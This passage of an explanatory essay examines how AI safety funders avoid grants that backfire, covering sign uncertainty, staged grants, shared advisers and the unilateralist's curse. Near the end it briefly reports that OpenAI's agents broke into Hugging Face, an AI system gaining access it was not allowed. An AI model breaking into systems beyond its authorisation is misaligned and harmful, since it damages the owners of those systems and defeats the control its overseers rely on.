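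One of that fund's managers later gave Green-Lowe a more specific reason. He thought the center blurred the difference between unreliable software and an AI that wipes out humanity, and feared it would give up a clear message to gain political influence. His concern that the center would not be alarming enough was the opposite of Karnofsky's in 2016. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which the center had openly discussed extinction.

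The five rejections were not fully independent, so they are weaker evidence against the center than they seem. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". If several funders ask the same few people in Washington, one person's poor opinion can count several times.

Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the argument, and the rejections do not prove the funders opposed advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed one of SB 1047's sponsors. Open Philanthropy said other advocacy organisations were doing "great work" and that there were too few donors to fund them all. The funders may have paid for too little advocacy and still been right to prefer other advocates. They would have a better answer to Green-Lowe if they could name the groups that took up the center's proposals after it closed.

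### When a policy might make things worse

Open Philanthropy had explained its preference for research years earlier, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (December 2020). It argued that for many policy goals it was unclear whether success would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in America and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that the effect could be positive or negative.

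It gave an example with two grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing:

0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

The second has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of benefit costs twice as much as with the first. A foundation that can accept many failures may therefore avoid grants that could backfire. Open Philanthropy concluded that it should mostly fund training, advice to governments, research into which goals were worth pursuing, and advocacy for the few goals it had come to trust. It had no firm list of those goals at the time.

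The example leaves out the risk that Congress will lose interest while the funder waits. If a year of research would show whether the second policy is harmful, and the funder could then drop it if necessary, waiting would raise the expected benefit from 20 units to 40, ignoring the price of the research. But if there is less than a 50% chance that Congress will still be interested a year later, the expected benefit of waiting falls below 20 and the funder should act now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a critic of Open Philanthropy, told Politico that people in Washington felt they would get "one shot" at AI before Congress stopped paying attention. He meant that they should not use it up on talk of extinction, but the prospect of losing Congress's attention is also the best argument for Green-Lowe's impatience.

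Open Philanthropy rejected the Center for AI Policy. It had praised the center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and it did not cite uncertainty about whether the grant would do good or harm as its reason. An unskilled lobbyist might annoy legislators whom later advocates need, or might only waste money, in which case the first grant in the example is the better comparison.

Some people in the field think the second danger is serious. In one online discussion, a contributor supported work on safety standards and controls on computing power if the proposals were specific, achievable and verifiable, but feared that vague campaigns to slow down AI would provoke opposition to later, better efforts. Another participant asked how much later those efforts would be, and thought the movement's leaders were "asleep at the wheel".

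Research on other movements does not settle this. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, discuss the "radical flank effect", in which radical activists change how an opponent treats moderate ones. A company facing protests may be more willing to negotiate with a polite group, or it may decide that everyone on that side is unreasonable. Studies have found both results. Campos and Schiff also describe Henry Spira, an animal-welfare campaigner with few resources who threatened companies such as Revlon with bad publicity while talking regularly to their staff. His demands were concrete, so the companies knew how to end the campaign. His example supports the contributor's preference for specific proposals, but it is also a reason to fund advocates who can make such demands.

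Open Philanthropy's favourite example combined research with advocacy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations paid for a study of the danger that its nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. The president of the Carnegie foundation, one of the two, arranged for the authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Ash Carter, one of the authors, stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' aides. The resulting programme had helped to eliminate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013.

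A foundation-funded expert thus helped write a law in the Senate, which is what critics feared the Horizon fellows would do. Nunn later spoke openly about Carnegie's part in it. He and Lugar were powerful senators whose aides were already working on a similar plan, so the study needed someone to take it to them but didn't need many advocates. No such senators were ready to take up the AI proposals that Green-Lowe described.

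### Does one large donor make grantees less frank?

Open Philanthropy had given the field about $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. They thought that depending on a few rich donors made a movement fragile, cited Bankman-Fried as proof, and preferred a broader base of smaller donors. But Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy for a while. A second large donor gives grantees some independence from the first, though it also exposes them to any scandal involving the second.

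They also suspected that close ties between donors and AI companies could stop the field's main organisations from funding anything too hostile to the industry's leaders. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a similar accusation about public campaigns for a pause. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether funders refuse because they don't want to upset a company or because they honestly believe a campaign would fail.

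Grantees can also censor themselves. In another online discussion, an effective altruist complained that groups funded by Open Philanthropy played down their fear of extinction to gain allies and influence. The critic did not think the foundation had asked for this, but believed that donors and grantees had both come to see plain speaking as embarrassing and counterproductive. The critic thought a group could be 20% or 30% more explicit without losing all its funding. A second participant thought that people also come to believe what suits their funding, and that boards choose leaders who fit it. This person added that groups sometimes become less frank when they don't trust the big safety donors to keep supporting them, since they then have to please funders who care less about extinction.

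All of this is testimony from people inside the movement, and nobody has compared what grantees say in public with what they say in private. RAND's reassuring study of biological attacks is some evidence to the contrary, but a large research organisation with many other funders can risk disappointing one of them more easily than a small advocacy group can.

After his group had closed, Green-Lowe published the rejection emails he had received and called the funders' lack of explanation "outrageous". He still referred to the individual grantmakers by letters instead of names, sent the five funders an advance copy so they could correct his facts, and said he would return to the work if someone funded it.

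## How funders try to prevent harm

When Karnofsky warned in 2016 that AI safety grants could backfire, he also set out principles for preventing this. Funders have since added other precautions, such as staged grants and public databases. Most of these measures slow funders down or lead them to reject some good projects.

### The principles of 2016

Karnofsky wanted his foundation to keep AI's benefits in mind while it worked on the risks, and to "act and communicate accordingly". He meant this to guard against exaggerated publicity. The approach has little downside as long as the speaker believes that AI will do more good than harm. If the evidence becomes more worrying, though, a foundation used to reassuring people may be slow to change its tone.

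The foundation applies the principle to its grants as well as its statements. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen mention its support for David Baker, who uses AI to develop vaccines for diseases such as hepatitis C and syphilis. They also want regulation to be proportionate to the danger, and often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. This position may reassure AI researchers, but it will annoy those who complained in 2023 that talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

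Karnofsky also wanted to concentrate on possible catastrophes rather than lesser risks. This stops a funder from raising the alarm about everything, but its grantees then spend their time on the most frightening subjects.

Another principle was to seek a lot of advice before making a major grant, so that someone better informed could spot a blunder in time. This took senior staff time, which Karnofsky considered scarcer than money in 2016. It also delays grants, which can do harm too. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the foundation was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and was now "playing catch-up". It was glad that a smaller independent fund had paid for some of that research in the meantime.

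Finally, Karnofsky preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, such as training more researchers, because nobody could predict when transformative AI would arrive or what form it would take. But such work is often useful to AI companies too. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback would easily have met this criterion, and it helped produce ChatGPT.

### Expert panels and calls for proposals

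Karnofsky wrote that the foundation would not have joined the 2015 grants competition if its own nontechnical staff had chosen the winners. A panel of experts makes it harder to fund a premature research agenda, and its approval gives a new subject some respectability. But leading researchers have little time, and a panel may pass over ideas that don't suit its members' tastes. For instance, the advisers who judged MIRI in 2016 had just written an agenda of their own.

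The newsletter FreakTakes argued in 2026 that new donors should make concentrated bets instead of following consensus. Its main example is Warren Weaver, who began running the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He put about 80% of the division's budget into what he later named molecular biology, for roughly two decades before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. For the first five years, many of the key experiments barely worked or didn't run at all. By 1965 molecular biology had produced 18 Nobel Prizes, and 15 of them went to people who had received Rockefeller money, on average about 20 years before the prize.

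A panel might well have stopped Weaver. But he is famous because he succeeded, and few people write about funders who spent 20 years on a field that failed. If molecular biology had failed, the main loss would have been the foundation's money. A funder that put 80% of its budget into one approach to AI safety could also draw most of the talent away from the others, so a mistake would do more harm than wasting the grants.

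A call for proposals can cause trouble, as one did in 2015 by being unclear about who was eligible and misleading about the size of the grants. A funder could catch such mistakes by showing a draft to a dozen likely applicants. That would take a few weeks, and it would give those people a head start unless everyone else had plenty of time to apply.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) avoided some of these problems. The foundation chose 21 research areas with its technical advisers and expected to spend about $40 million in five months. Applicants first sent only 300 words, and the foundation aimed to answer within two weeks. It then invited the strongest applicants to send plans and a budget, and tried to decide within about two months of the application. It described the call as "partly an experiment" to find out how much demand there was, and encouraged researchers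 to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

In its list of topics, the foundation put a star next to its favourites and a dagger next to those for which it would set a high bar. The foundation used these marks to show applicants what it wanted, but acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators already knew. One topic with a dagger was conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. The foundation later rewarded MIRI's early writing, which was work of this kind.

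### Small and staged grants

A funder can also start small. In the 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered grants of between $50,000 and $5 million. Written plans and a short video call would usually be enough for a small grant, but a larger one required more discussion of the foundation's doubts. A new organisation had to meet a higher standard than most other applicants.

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants. From 2017 on, it made more than 820 grants, averaging a little over $40,000 each. It was part of EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2026 its managers decided to close it, and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and plans none above about $1 million.

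Small grants suit new projects, because $25,000 can determine whether a pilot study happens. But they take more staff time per dollar than large grants, and keeping a grant small does not limit the harm it can do, because an alarming report or a tactless campaign costs little to produce.

Spreading money over many grants makes a funder's programme less likely to do harm overall, if the grants fail for different reasons. One grantmaker in the field doubted, in an online discussion, that any project could have more than a 60% or 70% chance of being good for the long-term future. Suppose a funder makes 100 equal grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the results are independent, the harmful grants have only about a 2% chance of outnumbering the good ones. If all 100 grants depend on the same assumption, they succeed or fail together,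 and the chance that the programme does harm overall is 40%. A single disaster could also cancel the programme's expected gain of 20 units.

Staged grants let a funder stop when it learns something discouraging. They work best if the funder has decided beforehand what would make it stop. Open Philanthropy published no criteria for stopping its three grants to MIRI. Staged grants can also leave the people doing the work unsure whether they will have a salary next year.

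### The unilateralist's curse

A researcher rejected by one funder can apply to another. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call directed applicants to other sources of money, including three programmes of the British government's AI Security Institute: grants for "systemic" AI safety, bounties for new ways to test models, and a programme for working with academics. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes an industry fund of over $10 million that chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals.

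Having several funders gives a good project other chances if one of them misjudges it, but it also gives a harmful project more chances to find a funder who overestimates it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone and the consequences affect everyone, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, even if they all mean well and nobody is biased.

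Suppose that five funders consider the same harmful project independently, and that each has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. Each rejects it 80% of the time, so the chance that at least one funds it is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If the five voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake. There are ten ways to pick three funders out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all of them, so the chance is:

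10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2 + 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 ≈ 6%

Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate the danger, but it would also let any of them veto a good project. If each wrongly rejects a good project 20% of the time, the chance that all five approve it is only:

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful project gets money | Chance that a good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
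| Any one of the five | 67% | Almost 100% |
| At least three | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

The best rule for deciding what to fund depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. If one project in ten is harmful, a majority vote does best when a harmful project does between about 0.84 times and 96 times as much damage as a good one does good. Above that range, it is better to let any one funder veto a project. Below it, it is better to let any one funder approve a project.

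Bostrom and colleagues used a more general model, in which each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If a project's harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, four people are enough to give it about a 50% chance of going ahead. The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders lower their bids. A funder who can't consult the others can similarly ask how good a project probably is if everyone else has turned it down.

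They calculated how much stricter funders should be in a simple case, where the true values of projects vary as much as the errors in funders' estimates. A funder acting alone should support any project with an estimated value above zero. With two funders, each should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least 1.

Bostrom and colleagues raised an objection to their own advice: much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They gave the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would presumably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. But they suggested that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, took the objection further, arguing that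 loyalty, conformity and the fear of losing funding already keep people from acting alone, so a general rule against it would do more harm than good.

The history of AI safety partly supports the reply, since most established AI researchers would have voted against MIRI's early writing. A funder should take the curse most seriously when a mistake would harm other people's work. If a bad grant would only waste money, one optimistic funder does little damage by making it.

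It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that some people lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that acting would be a mistake. Similarly, people who think AI safety grants do harm rarely become AI safety funders. A vote among funders would exclude most of them, so the result would probably be too optimistic.

### Advisers in common

The 6% figure holds only if the five funders make their mistakes independently. If three of them follow the same adviser, that adviser controls the majority, and the chance of funding the harmful project rises to 20%. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave a more extreme example. If 90% of people get their opinion from the same guru, the guru's view looks like a consensus, and the other 10% look like rebels even if they each came to the same opposing view independently.

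Funders of AI safety share advisers. One funder that rejected the Center for AI Policy admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington said. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, so their grants partly reflect one foundation's judgement. The foundation recognises the problem and welcomes independent advisers such as Longview Philanthropy. Even separate funders can support the same grantees. Open Philanthropy had funded SecureBio, which also received money from the industry's AI Safety Fund.

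Funders can reduce this problem by forming their opinions separately before they compare them. They can also pay people who disagree. Berger and Oehlsen note that their foundation had funded groups on both sides of the argument about AI and biological weapons, including RAND. The foundation also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views. Paying for disagreement costs money, can make a foundation look undecided, and leaves both sides dependent on the same donor.

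Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that started in 2026, separates some of these judgements. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to trust and how much. When several donors choose the same project, the larger donors pay more of its cost. According to EA Funds, the platform expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The method does not require a majority, so a donor who trusts an overoptimistic evaluator can presumably still fund a harmful project. If most donors trust the same evaluators, they will also repeat those evaluators' mistakes.

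### Personal ties and publicity

Disclosing personal ties helps outsiders judge how far to trust a funder's choices. It has few drawbacks beyond some loss of privacy, but it does not remove the bias. Waiving fees is a similarly limited precaution, as the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund shows. EA Funds said the managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, had just founded. Lightcone waived its 5% fees to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest.

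That waiver was worth at most about $140,000. A commenter pointed out that the managers would have a larger conflict of interest in choosing whom to fund, because the applicants would often be friends and former colleagues. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable as long as people recognised it.

The Transformative AI Fund plans to list its grants in a public database and explain a selection of them in quarterly reports. If the fund and a recipient agree that the work needs privacy, the fund will leave the grant out of the database and include it only in the totals. Research on biological weapons is an obvious reason for such an exception, but outsiders also have the most reason to want to check those grants.

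Funders can also plan for publicity. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced its grant winners without a press professional, which showed the need for a communications strategy. Karnofsky and his colleagues worked on one in 2016, before they had many grants to announce. Funders can decide in advance who will answer reporters and how to explain what a grant does not mean, although a famous donor may still get most of the coverage.

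Concern about reputation can also change what a funder will support. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing head wrote that some of the grants he most wanted to make created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included grants to individuals and companies, and grants for work close to policy. He gradually began to consider only grants the centre could comfortably handle. He thought this was a reasonable choice for the centre, but it was one of his reasons for leaving.

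Coefficient Giving tries to keep AI safety bipartisan, so that neither party comes to see the subject as belonging to its opponents. Its main donor, Good Ventures, makes this harder. Coefficient Giving said that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but not suit Good Ventures, and that groups on the right benefit from donors who are visibly on the right. It therefore looks for other donors to fund these groups.

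### Research that companies would have paid for

None of these precautions prevents a donor from paying for research that an AI company would have funded anyway. A company has commercial reasons to make its models safe, since harmful ones can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. It will spend on safety until the next dollar would earn more if spent on making models more capable. If a donor pays for safety research that the company can use, the company can cut its own safety spending and put the savings into faster development. In the worst case, the grant adds nothing to safety and speeds up AI a little.

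Companies would probably replace only part of the money. If a company cut its own safety research by 60 cents for every dollar that donors spent, each donated dollar would add only 40 cents' worth of research. Nobody appears to have measured the real figure. Berger and Oehlsen think that companies have comparatively weak incentives to invest in safety, which would mean that donations displace little company spending. But those incentives have probably grown since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

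The problem also varies with the subject. Companies have good reasons to look for the inputs that make their models misbehave, one of the starred topics in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, but less reason to study how countries could verify a treaty on AI. Independent testing is harder for companies to replace, because outsiders want results from someone else.

Some people go further and argue that research which prevents small accidents may also prevent the public alarm that would make governments act. There is some support for this from 2026, when Amodei and Altman called for slower development two months after the break-in. But an accident would have to be large enough to alarm politicians and small enough to contain, and nobody can arrange that. A funder that held back useful safety research in the hope of such an accident would be gambling with other people's safety.

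### The money from AI companies

Donors may soon have far more to give. According to EA Funds, Nan Ransohoff, who runs the climate programme at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Coefficient Giving spends about $1 billion a year on all its causes, according to FreakTakes. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion on paper in 2025, so the foundation could match that spending by giving away less than 1% of its stake a year. Employees of AI companies also hold valuable shares, and other funders are already planning how to use billions of dollars in donations from these employees.

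These sums are uncertain, because share prices can fall and donors can change their minds. Much of the money will also go to other causes, but even a small part of it would transform AI safety. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropy spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times as much as it spent on AI safety in 2024. This implies that AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024. If a tenth of Ransohoff's lower estimate went to the field, it would receive an extra $3.7 billion a year, five to eight times the 2024 total.

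Expert review would be hard to expand that quickly. A guess in one online essay put the number of people who seriously evaluate AI safety grants at 30 to 60 worldwide, with no explanation of the count. If 60 people had to place $3.7 billion a year, each would be responsible for about $62 million a year. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund gave away less than $35 million in its entire history.

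Hiring more evaluators might not be enough. The fund's outgoing head thought the larger bottleneck was noticing important ideas that others had missed. Full-time grantmakers spend little time doing research or running organisations, so they may not develop the necessary judgement. His fund had relied on part-time managers who did such work themselves. The new fund has chosen a full-time team, partly to answer applicants faster.

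More funders would also worsen the unilateralist's curse. With ten independent funders instead of five, each with the same 20% chance of error, a harmful project would be funded 89% of the time. Hundreds of AI company employees, each choosing their own grants, could make this worse. If they all use the same few advisers, they will make fewer independent mistakes, but each mistake will involve much more money.

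EA Funds wants early-stage funding to be "fast, and tolerant of failure". It expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. That is a good strategy when a failed grant achieves nothing, but it is much riskier when a failure can damage the whole field. A funder in a hurry also has less time to work out which grants could do such damage.

Coefficient Giving thinks new donors could also correct its blind spots and make policy groups less dependent on one source of funding. Many of its grantees want less than half of their income to come from Good Ventures, so each dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving also says it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety, though this is its own estimate, in an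 article meant to attract those donors.

But donors who made their money from AI companies are a less diverse source of funding than their number suggests. Their wealth depends on the shares of a few firms, so a fall in share prices could hit many of them at once. When FTX collapsed in 2022, grantees suddenly lost a large donor. Donors with wealth in AI companies may also hesitate to support anyone who wants to restrict those companies, and critics will suspect them of this even when it isn't true.

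Staged grants and public databases would be the easiest precautions to keep as funding grows, because they take relatively little of leading researchers' time. The Transformative AI Fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of the year and plans to publish figures on how quickly it answers applicants. It could also report how many applications it turned down because the work might do harm, and whether another funder then supported them.
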